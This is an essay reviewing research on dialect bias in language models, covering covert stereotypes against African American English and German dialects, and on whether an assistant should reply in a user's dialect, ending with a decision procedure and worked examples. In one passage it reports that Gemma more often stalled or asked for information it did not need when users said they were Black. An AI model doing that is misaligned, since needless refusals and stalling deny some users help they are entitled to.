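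Feedback training therefore seems to have removed overt bias, which people would notice, and left covert bias in place. The paper correctly describes the training as widening the gap between the two, but the gap widened because overt bias decreased. The evidence that covert bias got worse comes from comparing models of different sizes, where larger models were better at predicting AAE text and showed stronger covert stereotypes. The finding on feedback training rests on a single pair of models, both now old.

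A developer who asks a model what it thinks of Black people and gets a favorable answer has learned almost nothing about how the model will treat someone who writes in African American English.

### Newer models

Newer models still show the pattern that Hofmann and colleagues found. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, partly on their judgements about writers. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, each in two versions, one of them in AAE. On average, the share of "yes" answers was 69 percentage points lower for AAE when the question was whether the writer seemed educated, and 31 points lower when it was whether the person was worth hiring. Yet when the texts differed only in the person's name, all 19 models slightly favoured Black names over white ones for hiring. Companies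 have apparently trained away discrimination by name, which is easy to check for, but not discrimination by dialect.

Those gaps are probably larger than an ordinary message would produce. They come from only 15 pairs of self-introductions, which the researcher wrote by adding AAE features from a list. But the gaps were in the same direction for all 19 models.

The bias also grows when a model sees the two varieties together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on twelve traits, from intelligence to rudeness. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences were small to moderate, and the largest was in how articulate the writer seemed. When they rated both versions in one prompt, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Using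 a model to rank job applications or essays may therefore amplify the bias, because the model has to compare them with one another.

The problem extends beyond AAE and beyond race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They paired each of 350 passages from dialect Wikipedia articles with a standard German translation corrected by a native speaker. They presented the two versions to the model as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B", then asked it either to assign adjectives to the writers or to write a short profile of each and recommend, for example, which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

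GPT-5 Mini gave virtually every adjective meaning "uneducated" to the dialect writer and every one meaning "educated" to the standard German writer. In decisions about education and jobs, it followed the stereotype about 95 percent of the time. Whenever a larger and a smaller model from the same family differed significantly in their decisions, the larger one was more biased against dialect writers. When Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passages with standard German full of random errors, the models showed less bias on every trait except friendliness.

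The test inflates the scores by forcing a choice. The model must assign each adjective to one of two writers who say the same thing, so even a very slight leaning produces a nearly perfect score if it is consistent. The results therefore show that the leaning exists and which way it goes, but not that GPT-5 Mini would express such a judgement unprompted to a Bavarian who asked it for a recipe.

Contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found for race, replacing the passage with a label, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect", usually made the bias worse. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between the label and the passage showed a significant difference, and in 88 percent of those the label produced more bias. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that labelling the tweets increased the bias of two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons. A likely explanation is that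 companies have trained models to be careful with the word "Black" but not with "Bavarian". If so, a developer who mentions the user's dialect in the prompt, hoping for more considerate replies, may get less considerate ones.

### When users state who they are

All of these experiments made models judge people, which most users never ask them to do. Haq and Saldías (2026) studied ordinary answers instead in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he gave no biography and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish or standard English.

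Gemma failed to give a proper answer more often when the user said in a biography that he was Black than when he said he was white. It rarely refused outright and mostly asked for information it did not need. It answered far more reliably when the instruction was in AAE. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes the model react to words for identity and overlook dialect. On a simpler reading of their counts, the biography seems to have caused most of the failures and the dialect made little difference, since Gemma answered the AAE instructions about as reliably as standard ones with no biography.

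The answers to dialect instructions were also closer to the Wikipedia text and more negative in tone, but both effects were very small. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers drafted it with a language model's help and checked it against descriptions of AAE, but not with native speakers, and they acknowledge that it isn't natural speech. It is close to the kind of caricature that AAE speakers object to in chatbots, so the experiment shows how models react to a few obvious signals, not how they treat people who actually write in AAE.

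Individual answers from the study show how treatment can be unequal without being rude. Answers about a former congressman's criminal case mostly used vague phrases like "legal trouble" when users had said they were Black or Singaporean, while answers given under the dialect instructions stated the conviction and the prison term. In another case, the answer to a user presented as a Black sales executive finished a sentence about anarchism in Algeria by wishing him luck with his sales work. When the same user was presented as white or Singaporean, the answer contained only the sentence about Algeria.

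### What this asks of a reply

A tenant might write, "my landlord be cutting the heat off at night, can he do that". A model that reads the habitual "be" as "is" may treat the problem as a single breakdown and suggest calling for a repair. A model that understands that the landlord does this regularly will explain what landlords generally have to provide, tell her to write down the dates and temperatures, and say where she can complain. She should get the same help as someone who wrote "my landlord regularly turns off the heating at night". If the model leaves out the exceptions or explains what a lease is only when answering her, it has treated her as less capable.

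Taking her message as seriously as the standard version is partly a matter of tone. She describes a cold flat without jokes or slang, so the reply needs none either. A cheerful "I got you!" would be as out of place here as in a reply to the standard version.

The model can't reliably infer her race, schooling or income from her grammar. People with every level of education speak AAE, and not everyone who uses its features is Black. The model can mention free legal advice if it would do so for any tenant with this problem, but not because her English made her seem poor. It can use what she says about herself, so if she mentions that she works as a paralegal, it can skip the basics. But it should use such facts only where they bear on the question. The good wishes for the sales executive, for example, had no bearing on the sales executive's question.

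The same care applies to text that she will never see. A housing office might use a model to summarise complaints and sort them by urgency. All 19 models in the tests were more likely to find anger in a message when it was in AAE. Describing her as "an angry tenant with limited English" would add two claims she never made, and the reader may act on them. The model should report that the landlord repeatedly turns off the heat at night. If the office needs a ranking, the model should assess each complaint separately against stated criteria, such as how long the heat has been off and whether there are children in the home. This won't remove the bias, but it avoids the side-by-side comparison that makes it worse.

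Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell what a message means. Someone might ask, "my sister been married, can she file her taxes as single?" In spoken AAE, a stressed "been" would mean that the sister married long ago and is still married. Without the stress, the sentence could also mean that she was married at some point. Writing doesn't show the stress, and the answer depends on whether she is still married. The model should ask "Is she married now?" rather than "What do you mean by 'been'?", which would make the writer explain their own grammar.

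A model should ask a question only if the answer would change its advice. Each of Gemma's needless requests for more information adds an extra turn for the user, and if dialect speakers get more of them, they get worse service even when every question is polite. Often the model can cover both meanings at once, for example by explaining that the sister generally can't file as single if she was still married on the last day of the year, but generally can if her divorce was final by then.

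## Deciding whether to answer in dialect

A tenant who writes in African American English that her landlord keeps cutting off the heat needs correct advice first of all, but the model also has to choose which variety of English to give it in. A developer has four basic policies to choose from. The model can always answer in standard English, always mirror the user's variety, adapt to the setting (standard English for a tax question, dialect for a joke), or let the user choose a variety in the conversation or the settings.

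A model that always answers in the standard variety denies some speakers their own, while one that mirrors the user's dialect risks caricature. A model that adapts to the setting has to guess which settings call for dialect, and speakers disagree about that. Letting users choose avoids the guessing, but they have to know they can choose and then make the effort to do so.

### How people adjust to each other

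People make the same decision whenever they talk to someone who speaks differently, mostly without noticing. Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others have developed since the 1970s, describes how people shift toward the other person's way of speaking (convergence) or away from it (divergence). In *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991), Giles, Coupland and Coupland mention a travel agent whose pronunciation moved toward that of her clients, who came from many backgrounds.

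In one experiment, a man with a very English accent questioned people who were learning Welsh and valued being Welsh. When one of his questions called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", the learners answered in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral question, and some added Welsh words. People use accent and dialect to show which group they belong to, so a listener can hear a shift toward her own dialect as friendliness or as a claim to belong to her group.

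Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, set out principles that predict how people will receive a speaker's attempt to adjust to their way of talking. People's expectations about how much adjustment is appropriate depend on the setting and on the history between the groups. Adjustment improves rapport and understanding when it is well calibrated and harms them when it isn't. People rarely want others to match their style completely, according to *Interlocutors' Age Impacts Teenagers' Online Writing Style*, a study of how teenagers write to people of different ages. Too much matching can come across as parody or as talking down.

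Speakers trying to match someone's speech also misjudge how that person talks. In experiments that Giles and colleagues report, people of high and low status who initially sounded alike came to sound less alike, because each moved toward the speech they expected from someone of the other's status. A model can make the same mistake with an AAE speaker. Her message may contain only a single missing copula, and a model that shifts toward a stereotype of Black speech will sound less like her.

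Using more dialect than the other person implies a stronger claim to the dialect. Giles and colleagues imagine someone whose old school friend teases them for seeming aloof, and who answers in broader local speech than the friend's to show who is really the local. They count this as a kind of divergence, although it begins as convergence. A chatbot that uses more AAE than the user makes the same claim, but unlike the person in the example, it didn't grow up in the community.

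Listeners also judge a speaker's motives for switching. In one experiment, French Canadians responded more warmly to an English Canadian's switch to French when they thought he wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they thought the situation had forced him to. A chatbot that switches to AAE gives its user little reason to assume a good motive, and she may well conclude that a company has decided what people like her want to hear.

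A model can keep its usual way of writing without alienating a user who writes in dialect. Similarly, a pharmacist from Ohio can answer a customer from Glasgow in her own accent without offending him, as long as she understood his question.

### Chatbots copy their users more than people do

In general style, chatbots already accommodate to an unusual degree. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, including 5,000 in English. For any type of word t, the measure is a difference between two probabilities:

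convergence = P(reply contains t, given that the message contained t) − P(reply contains t)

If a chatbot uses a negative word in 40 percent of its replies overall, but in 61 percent of its replies to messages that contain one, its convergence on negation is 0.21. Blevins found that value for ChatGPT in English, and 0.08 for users replying to ChatGPT. Averaged over nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users 0.035. On common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. The users behaved much like people in two collections of human conversations, while ChatGPT converged more than people usually do.

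Some of the noun figure must come from shared subject matter, although Blevins tried to limit this by choosing nouns that have synonyms. The transcripts come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the study did not measure dialect. Its result is compatible with De Timmerman and colleagues' finding that models use less AAE than its speakers do, because a model can copy a user's nouns and negatives far more than a friend would and still use almost none of her grammar. A developer who tells a model to match the user is therefore asking for more copying from a system that already copies too much. This may partly explain why imitation prompts produce exaggeration, though Blevins did not test it.

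### What Black Americans say they want

*My LLM might Mimic AAE*, the study that produced the Mixtral interview full of "wuz" and "dat", also asked 104 Black Americans what they wanted from AI. It presented seven scenarios, including an assistant for work, an assistant for personal tasks, a customer service bot, a teaching avatar and tools that complete the user's emails and text messages. For each, participants chose one of five answers: always standard English, always AAE, automatic matching, an option to switch between them, or no preference as long as the system works.

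More participants chose standard English or the option to switch than anything else. They leaned toward standard English in formal settings and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Standard English was especially popular for email, and automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere.

Automatic matching did better in the text-message scenario, where the tool writes as the user, to her friends, and has to match her style to be of any use. An assistant answers as itself, so this result doesn't support making it talk like its user.

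The participants came from a paid research website and 81 of them had attended college, so they may not represent Black Americans in general. They also had to imagine most of these products. Their answers don't show developers what people in Lagos or Kingston want.

GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral were given a few real examples of AAE, then continued passages from recorded interviews and tweets. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated texts without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. They scored whether a text sounded like something a Black American would say, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The real interview speech averaged 0.39, and the three models averaged between 0.85 and 1.01. The study concludes that the models' AAE was about as authentic as transcribed speech.

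That conclusion is probably too generous. On whether the text contained AAE features, the real speakers scored 0.18 and the models scored between 0.72 and 1.18. A text can score higher than real people at sounding Black by containing more of what readers expect, which is how caricature works. The real tweets, which came from a collection of AAE posts, scored below zero on both questions.

Reassuringly, the annotators mostly disagreed that the models were making fun of Black speech. Llama's tweets were the exception, scoring 0.14 for mockery against −0.79 for the real ones. These averages can also hide very bad individual texts, such as the Mixtral interview. None of the texts was an assistant's reply, and people can find an imitation of an interviewee convincing but still not want an assistant to answer them that way.

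### What happens when a chatbot uses AAE

In two experiments, AAE speakers reacted to a chatbot that itself used AAE. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ+ and drag communities. Each participant watched two short videos and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman had worn. Participants had help from an agent that used standard English for one video and from an agent that used their own variety for the other.

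The agents gave only the beginning of an answer, such as "Of course, I'm fairly certain it's" or, in the AAE version, "Fa sho, kinda certain it's". Participants then chose whether to use the agent's answer or work it out alone. The study measured reliance as the share of questions on which they used the agent. Afterwards, participants rated each agent and said which they preferred.

The table gives the direction of each difference and its size in standard deviations (d). Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

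| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | more on the standard agent, 0.12 | no significant difference |
| Trust | more in the standard agent, 0.19 | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | more with the standard agent, 0.20 | no significant difference |
| Frustration | less with the standard agent, 0.21 | less with the standard agent, 0.25 |
| Sense of a social presence | no significant difference | more with the slang agent, 0.23 |
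| Overall preference | standard agent, 0.44 | no significant difference |

AAE speakers preferred the standard agent fairly clearly, but the dialect barely changed their behaviour. The figures leave out about a fifth of the AAE speakers, because Basoah and colleagues analysed only the 399 who said that the AAE agent "definitely" used AAE and that the standard agent did not use it at all. This excluded anyone who noticed only a little AAE or found it too unconvincing to count.

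*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied how much AAE the chatbot used. The researchers took 100 scripted conversations in which one side plays a role like doctor, teacher or shop assistant. They had Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrite that side's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and still often used it rated the results.

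The standard version did best on every characteristic, with especially large gaps in trustworthiness and in how well the chatbot suited its role. Light and medium AAE were about as inoffensive as the standard. Heavy AAE did worst overall. It differed from the other levels mainly in respelling, averaging more than three altered pronunciations per turn. The prompts had specified the language of a middle-aged African American woman, but raters said most of the models sounded like a young man.

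The results changed when the chatbot had a voice. Finch and colleagues used a speech program to copy the voice of an AAE speaker from a recorded interview, and eight raters compared it with a standard American voice. The African American voice did best when it read standard English. Raters found it easier to talk to, more like themselves and better suited to its role, and they were more willing to use it. With light AAE it also scored higher than the standard voice on warmth, but with heavy AAE it generally did worse here too. The gains were modest, and each accent came from one recorded speaker, so the raters may have just liked one voice better. But the result suggests that a voice chatbot, unlike a text one, can sound familiar to AAE speakers without any change to its words.

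Both experiments tested a chatbot that starts using AAE by itself. The questions about the videos were in standard English, and so were the user's lines in the scripted conversations. Accommodation theory would predict the worst reception in this case, which greatly limits what the results show about a policy of mirroring. A reply in light AAE to someone who had just written in AAE might do better.

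### Stigma, bad imitation or the wrong role

AAE speakers might prefer a chatbot that writes in standard English because they have absorbed the view that AAE is improper, because the models' AAE was bad, or because they expect standard English from a machine doing a job. There is a little evidence for each explanation.

Some comments in the study by Basoah and colleagues plainly express standard language ideology. One participant said the AAE agent "sounds like they don't know how to speak proper English". But the researchers labelled only 1.6 percent of the AAE speakers' comments as calling the agent's language improper and 3.4 percent as calling it unnatural. Far more people said the standard agent was easier to understand (15.6 percent) or mentioned its formality (11.6 percent). "More professional" can be a polite way of saying "more proper", so the counts probably understate the stigma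 by an unknown amount.

The imitation was poor in places. One of the ten AAE lines was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", which uses "be" for the colour of one watch in one video. AAE grammar does not allow "be" for a single fact like that. The AAE lines could also sound less confident than the standard ones, since "kinda certain" is weaker than "fairly certain". A participant who relied less on the AAE agent may have been responding to the hedge. GPT-4 had written the lines, and the researchers kept a line if at least four of five online raters, who could be of any background, picked AAE from a list of dialects. This check tests whether people recognise a line as AAE, and a stereotype could easily pass it.

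Bad imitation doesn't explain everything, however. In the text experiment by Finch and colleagues, the light and medium versions scored well on grammar and preserving meaning, and were no more offensive than the standard version. Yet they were rated as less trustworthy and less suited to the role. Contempt for Black speech alone doesn't explain the results well either, because the African American voice did no worse than the standard one. Expectations about the role may be part of the explanation, though with eight raters this is only a hint. A participant in the other experiment said that the standard agent "sounds normal and like an actual AI". People are used to chatbots that use the standard, and Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences might change as other dialects become familiar.

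A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would compare three kinds of replies to people who had written in African American English (AAE): replies written by AAE speakers, AAE replies written by a model, and replies in standard English. All the replies would be equally confident.

The cause of this preference matters less to a developer than it might seem. A woman who wants her work emails in standard English because employers look down on AAE is right about many employers, and she should get what she asks for. Overriding her because she has supposedly absorbed a prejudice would be condescending. Still, because stigma may have shaped the preference measured in 2025, developers shouldn't treat it as permanent. A majority preference for standard English also doesn't justify refusing someone who asks for AAE.

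### Who may use a dialect, and who has to ask

The surveys reflect a dispute about whether a machine should use a community's dialect at all. Basoah and colleagues argue against it on grounds of identity. Speaking AAE is tied to belonging to a community, and many speakers learn it from their families as their first language. They argue that a chatbot belongs to no community, so when it uses AAE it takes on an identity it has no right to, however good its grammar. One participant disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

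The same reasoning may explain why Queer slang speakers were more relaxed. Most of them picked up the slang later in life, and it varies a lot between age groups, so a stranger's use of it may feel less like an intrusion. This is the researchers' interpretation, which they did not test.

One difficulty with the argument is that a chatbot doesn't belong to the American middle class either, yet few people complain that it writes like an American college graduate. The best answer is that nobody loses a job or a court case for speaking standard English, so its speakers lose nothing when a machine uses it. AAE speakers can be harmed in these ways for their dialect, and they may reasonably resent a company that uses it to seem friendly. The argument is much weaker when a speaker asks for help with her own text, because she will send it under her name and the model's identity hardly matters.

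People on the other side of the dispute object that if a chatbot uses AAE only on request, AAE speakers have to do the work. They have to find out that they can ask, decide what to call their variety, and hope that the result isn't embarrassing. They already adapt to machines that don't understand them. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* cites research in which speech recognition systems had an error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white ones, and other research on the frustration of having to change one's speech for a voice assistant.

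There is evidence for both complaints. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study by Basoah and others in which Black users of AI writing tools felt alienated when the tools failed to recognise AAE and also when the tools tried to imitate it.

The two sides conflict less than they appear to. Neither defends a model that misunderstands AAE, so speakers should never have to translate their questions. The remaining question is which variety the model should answer in, and a company can make it easy for users to ask for the one they want. It can tell every user, including those who write in the standard, that they can ask for another variety at any time, and the model can then keep to their choice. Standardization would no longer be silent, and dialect speakers would not be singled out, as they would be if only the replies to them carried a note. The survey supports this arrangement, since participants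 chose a switch more often than automatic matching.

Some people will lose out if a model waits to be asked before using dialect. In nearly 9 percent of their comments on the video experiment, AAE speakers said that the AAE agent resonated with them, and one said that "her answers felt more like me talking". Someone like this may never think to ask for dialect. That is a real loss, but it seems less harmful than showing her a caricature of herself. She can still ask for dialect in her next message, but if she has just read a caricature, she may not come back.

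### A decision procedure

These considerations lead to a standard default with an easy way out of it, except where the user has written in a separate language. A model can work through the decision in this order:

1. If the user has named a variety, use it, and keep using it until they say otherwise.
2. If other people will read or hear the text, choose the variety by what the user wants from those people. The way the user typed the request is a poor guide to this.
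3. If the user has written in a creole and named no variety, answer in the creole, just as the model would answer French in French.
4. If the user has written in a dialect of English and named no variety, answer in plain standard English. Match the message in length, directness and formality, and keep the user's own words for things, but don't add dialect grammar or spelling.
5. Check that every fact and condition has survived. If the model's command of the variety is too weak to be sure of that, tell the user and give the essential facts in the standard as well.

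The evidence for the fourth step comes almost entirely from AAE speakers, so applying that step to Scots or Singlish is an extrapolation. The third step is based on the status of creoles as languages. None of these studies measured creole speakers' preferences, so a developer who serves them should ask what they prefer.

Suppose someone writes, "my mama be taking her pressure pill every morning but she ain't take it today, can she take two tomorrow?" The user hasn't named a dialect and wants the answer for her own use, so the reply should be in plain standard English: "No, she shouldn't take two. Tomorrow she should take her usual pressure pill at the usual time. If she has missed more than one day, or feels unwell, call her pharmacist or doctor." The reply keeps the phrase "pressure pill" instead of switching to "antihypertensive medication", and it doesn't add a slang greeting or a remark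 about her mama.

AAE grammar would add little here and could do harm. A misplaced habitual "be" in the second sentence would turn an instruction for tomorrow into a statement about what her mother generally does. If the user then writes "say it how we talk", the model should do so without changing the dose or the serious tone.

Suppose a user writes, "Abeg, explain inflation for Pidgin." The user has named the variety, so even a very clear answer in English would fail. The whole explanation should be in Pidgin, so an English paragraph that opens with "abeg" isn't enough. It can keep terms like "inflation" and "interest rate", because the user will meet them in the news. It should also be as complete as an English one. The user asked for a different language, not a simpler explanation, so leaving out the central bank and talking only about the price of rice would be condescending. If the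 model's Pidgin isn't good enough to explain the central bank, it should say so and offer that part in English.

The third user wants a short toast in Patwa for her grandmother's eightieth birthday. She will speak the words herself, so the objection about a machine's identity has little force. But her family will notice anything that sounds wrong, and a model that knows nothing about the grandmother is likely to fall back on stereotypes such as rum and reggae. It should therefore ask for a detail or two, such as what the grandchildren call her and what she always says to them. Then it can write the toast and invite the user to change any line she wouldn't say.

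The model shouldn't ask a user who wants a toast in Patwa to prove that she is Jamaican. But if she mentions that she doesn't speak Patwa and that the toast is for a colleague, the model can warn her that the guests may hear a full toast in Patwa as mockery. It can suggest a toast in English with a single line of Patwa, and that she try it out on a Jamaican friend first.

The last request is for a cover letter in "English with a bit of Scots in it". The model should follow the applicant's choice, even though most people in the American survey would want standard English for something this formal. Since the applicant asked for only "a bit", the letter can be in ordinary professional English, with "outwith" for "outside", which is normal in Scottish offices, and perhaps one or two Scots words in a sentence about where the applicant grew up. It shouldn't contain "och aye" or use "nae" for every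 "not".

The model may know something about the reader that the applicant hasn't considered. If the employer could be outside Scotland, the model can add one line after the letter: "An employer outside Scotland may not know 'outwith', so I can change it if you'd like." This lets the applicant decide without criticising their English.

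## Choosing the grammar, words and spelling of a dialect reply

A user who tells an assistant to "say it how we talk" has chosen the variety for the reply, but not which of its features to use. Linguists have recorded dozens of grammatical features for many varieties of English, and each variety also has its own words and sometimes its own spellings. No speaker uses all of a variety's features at once, and speakers accept some features from each other that they don't want from an assistant.

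### Features to understand and features to use

Jio Oh and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST and at Amazon, built *DialectLLM* around this difference. Their system produces sample conversations in nine national varieties of English and keeps two lists of grammatical features for each variety. The first list contains features that users may write and a model must understand. The second is much shorter and contains the features a model should produce.

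The word "like" shows why the lists differ. A model has to know that "like" in "I am, like, really tired" is not a comparison. All the linguists who assessed this use of "like", including the one for American English, said that it was common in their country and that a model should not copy it. Americans often use "like" this way but don't expect it in a chatbot's answer about mortgages, so leaving some features out of replies does not single out dialect speakers.

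Earlier systems made no such distinction. Most took their rules from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which 84 linguists recorded which of 235 grammatical features occur in 77 varieties. *Trans-EnV* (2025), for example, selects the features the atlas marks as most strongly present in a variety and has a model apply them to standard text. Oh and colleagues ran it on advice about where to eat on a road trip. The Australian version began "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!" and later called roadside restaurants the "goodest" bet.

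Some Australians do end sentences with "but", and many say "like". The sentence fails because it combines features that rarely occur together and that people seldom use in this kind of text. The atlas records what speakers do somewhere, not what a helpful reply should contain. It also covers only grammar, so the advice kept the American term "parking lots". *Trans-EnV* was meant to test whether models understand unfamiliar English, and exaggeration does less harm in such a test than in a reply.

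### How the ratings work

Oh and colleagues also took their candidate grammar rules from eWAVE, but had people from each country judge them again. No similar atlas exists for words and spellings, so they had two models search the web for pairs such as "parking lot" and "car park", and a third model check the results. One linguist then judged the features of each of the American, Australian, British and Canadian varieties. Three native speakers or linguists judged those of each of the Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish varieties by majority vote. The three Nigerians came from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds, because one person's English could hardly represent the whole country's.

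They rated how common each feature was from 1 to 4, and the system turned the rating into a probability.

| Rating | Meaning | Chance that the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speakers don't use it | 0% |
| 2 | It exists but is rare | 30% |
| 3 | It is common, but so is the American form | 60% |
| 4 | Speakers expect it, and the American form sounds wrong | 100% |

"Ring" for "call" got a 3 in British English, because British people say both "I'll ring you" and "I'll call you". The raters also said yes or no to a model producing each grammatical feature. Even a very common feature can get a "no", and the system then uses it only in the version of a conversation that imitates users.

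The percentages are rules of thumb, not measurements of how often people use a feature. For words and spellings, the raters' instructions defined a rating of 2 as something a model should understand but not generate, yet the system inserts these items 30 percent of the time. A developer who uses this method to write replies should set that figure to zero.

The new ratings agreed with the atlas for only 34 percent of grammatical features, and the list approved for models agreed with it for 16 percent. In the variety with the most rejections, raters rejected about 90 percent of the atlas features for model replies. Although that is the maximum, it suggests that a dialect's full atlas entry, when included in a model's prompt, mostly lists features the model should avoid.

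### An Irish linen closet

Oh and colleagues show how the two systems differ by printing a user's request for tips on tidying a linen closet, along with each system's Irish version of it.

| American original | *Trans-EnV* | *DialectLLM* |
|---|---|---|
| organize | organize | organise |
| my linen closet | me linen closet | me hot press |
| better | more good | better |
| Do you have any tips | Thou have any tips | What tips ye have |

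*Trans-EnV* changed only the grammar and produced a "thou" that Irish raters called archaic. *DialectLLM* changed the grammar less and added a local spelling and a local word, "hot press", which means a heated cupboard for sheets and towels. An Irish reader would expect both the word and the spelling even in a shop's catalogue.

As a made-up example, suppose that a sentence like this one has three eligible edits, and that raters gave "organise" a 4 and "hot press" and "ye" a 3 each. The expected number of edits is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The chance that all three appear is 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the chance of exactly two is 0.48, and the chance that only "organise" appears is 0.16. Nearly two thirds of the versions therefore leave out at least one feature that the dialect allows.

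That is closer to how people write than applying every feature everywhere, since speakers use most features only some of the time. But the system chooses each edit independently, while the features of real messages tend to cluster. Someone who writes "ye" to a friend is probably writing informally in other ways too.

If the raters decide that a model should not say "ye", only "organise" and "hot press" remain, and the expected number of edits falls to 1.6. The printed specimen is labelled as the restrained version but keeps "ye". This does little harm because the specimen is a user's message, but some of the speakers who later compared replies objected to "ye" coming from an assistant. "Ye" is also usually plural in Ireland, so an assistant that used it to address a single user would be making a grammatical mistake.

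An assistant could answer the message, "Fold each set of sheets and store it inside one of its pillowcases. Keep the sets you use most at the front of the hot press, and organise the rest by bed size." The noun "hot press" and the spelling "organise" make this an Irish reply, and neither stands out.

### How strong the preference for restraint is

Oh and colleagues tested the two lists by showing native speakers pairs of replies. One reply could use any feature that users might write, and the other only the features approved for models. Three speakers of each variety judged 100 pairs, and the middle judgement counted. On average across the Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish varieties, speakers preferred the reply limited to approved features in about 81 percent of pairs and the other reply in 4 percent, and had no preference in the rest.

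Results for individual dialects varied widely around the average. Speakers preferred the restrained reply in 99 percent of the Irish pairs but only 53 percent of the Indian pairs. They saw no clear difference in another 41 percent of the Indian pairs.

The researchers had also strongly hinted to raters that replies should contain less dialect. In a companion experiment, which compared the system with *Trans-EnV*, they told speakers that users may say things like "ain't got none" but that the model "generally should not". They say the comparison of the two lists repeated that procedure. The raters who drew up the lists had also read that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner". A rater who follows these instructions will choose the reply with less dialect even if they would prefer more, so the 81 percent partly reflects the instructions rather than the raters' own preferences.

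Obedience is probably only part of the explanation. The speakers gave specific reasons. One Nigerian rater, for example, praised a restrained reply for its "neighbourly" tone and found the missing articles in the reply in fuller dialect overdone. In a separate experiment, Finch and colleagues also found that heavy AAE did worst with AAE speakers. Still, the exact figure deserves little weight.

The raters also never saw a reply in standard English, so the result shows that they preferred less dialect to more, but not whether they would have preferred none. No one compared the version that adds the approved grammar with one that has only local words and spellings, which the system can also produce. The Australian road-trip advice suggests that this comparison would have been useful, since even its restrained version begins "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!" The single Australian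 linguist had evidently approved that "there".

*DiaLLM* (2026), a separate project with a similar name, still treats the atlas as a target. It used a language model to judge dialect writing, told the model to ignore fluency, and in one set-up gave it the complete eWAVE list for the variety. A judge with those instructions may reward the stacking of features that speakers complained about.

### Knowing which variety to write

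A model can choose features well only if it knows which variety they belong to. Oh and colleagues turned their conversations into a benchmark and gave 17 models two tasks: naming the variety of a conversation and picking which of several replies suited it. The best models were right about 70 percent of the time. No model averaged as high as 40 percent on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised it in 33 percent of cases and called it American in 31 percent.

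Canadian English is difficult partly because it mixes British and American conventions, which a model may have learned to keep apart. Canadians generally write "colour", as the British do, but "organize", as Americans do. When the models that helped build the dataset wrote text, they put "organise" in Canadian English, used "aubergine" in Australian English although Australians say "eggplant", and used British spelling in Philippine English, which follows American spelling. They seem to have treated all non-American English as British.

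All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest ones. Fine-tuning on the same data also raised small models' scores to around 90 percent. Choosing among finished replies is easier than writing one. But the mistakes are easy to check for, and they matter most in vocabulary. A British user who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear. When a user asks for "my dialect" and the conversation leaves real doubt about which one they mean, the model should ask.

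The benchmark by Oh and colleagues treats each country as having one English, so it doesn't distinguish Dublin English from Donegal English. It leaves out African American English (AAE) and all creoles. It also leaves out idioms and cultural references, because models that tried to adapt these introduced stereotypes.

The absence of AAE matters because the Irish solution works less well for it. AAE has no separate standard spelling, and much of the vocabulary outsiders associate with it is slang that belongs to particular ages and places. A model that looks for AAE equivalents of "hot press" and "organise" is likely to produce dated slang and invented spellings.

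### What respelling does to a speaker

Eye dialect, in the strict sense, is a respelling that shows no difference in pronunciation. In *eye-dialect*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Preston (2003) gives the example "sez". Nearly everyone pronounces "says" that way, so the spelling conveys nothing about the speaker's accent and only marks them as "boorish, nonstandard, ignorant".

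He adds that many people now use the term for any spelling that suggests a dialect, including "dat" for "that", which does represent a different sound. The distinction is useful because "wuz" is wrong in any reply, while "dat" at least records something that some people say. But even an accurate respelling can do harm. Preston (2000), in *Mowr and mowr bayud spellin'*, reports that respelling what people said in interviews, even with good intentions, lowers readers' opinion of the speaker's status and intelligence and sometimes makes the text hard to understand.

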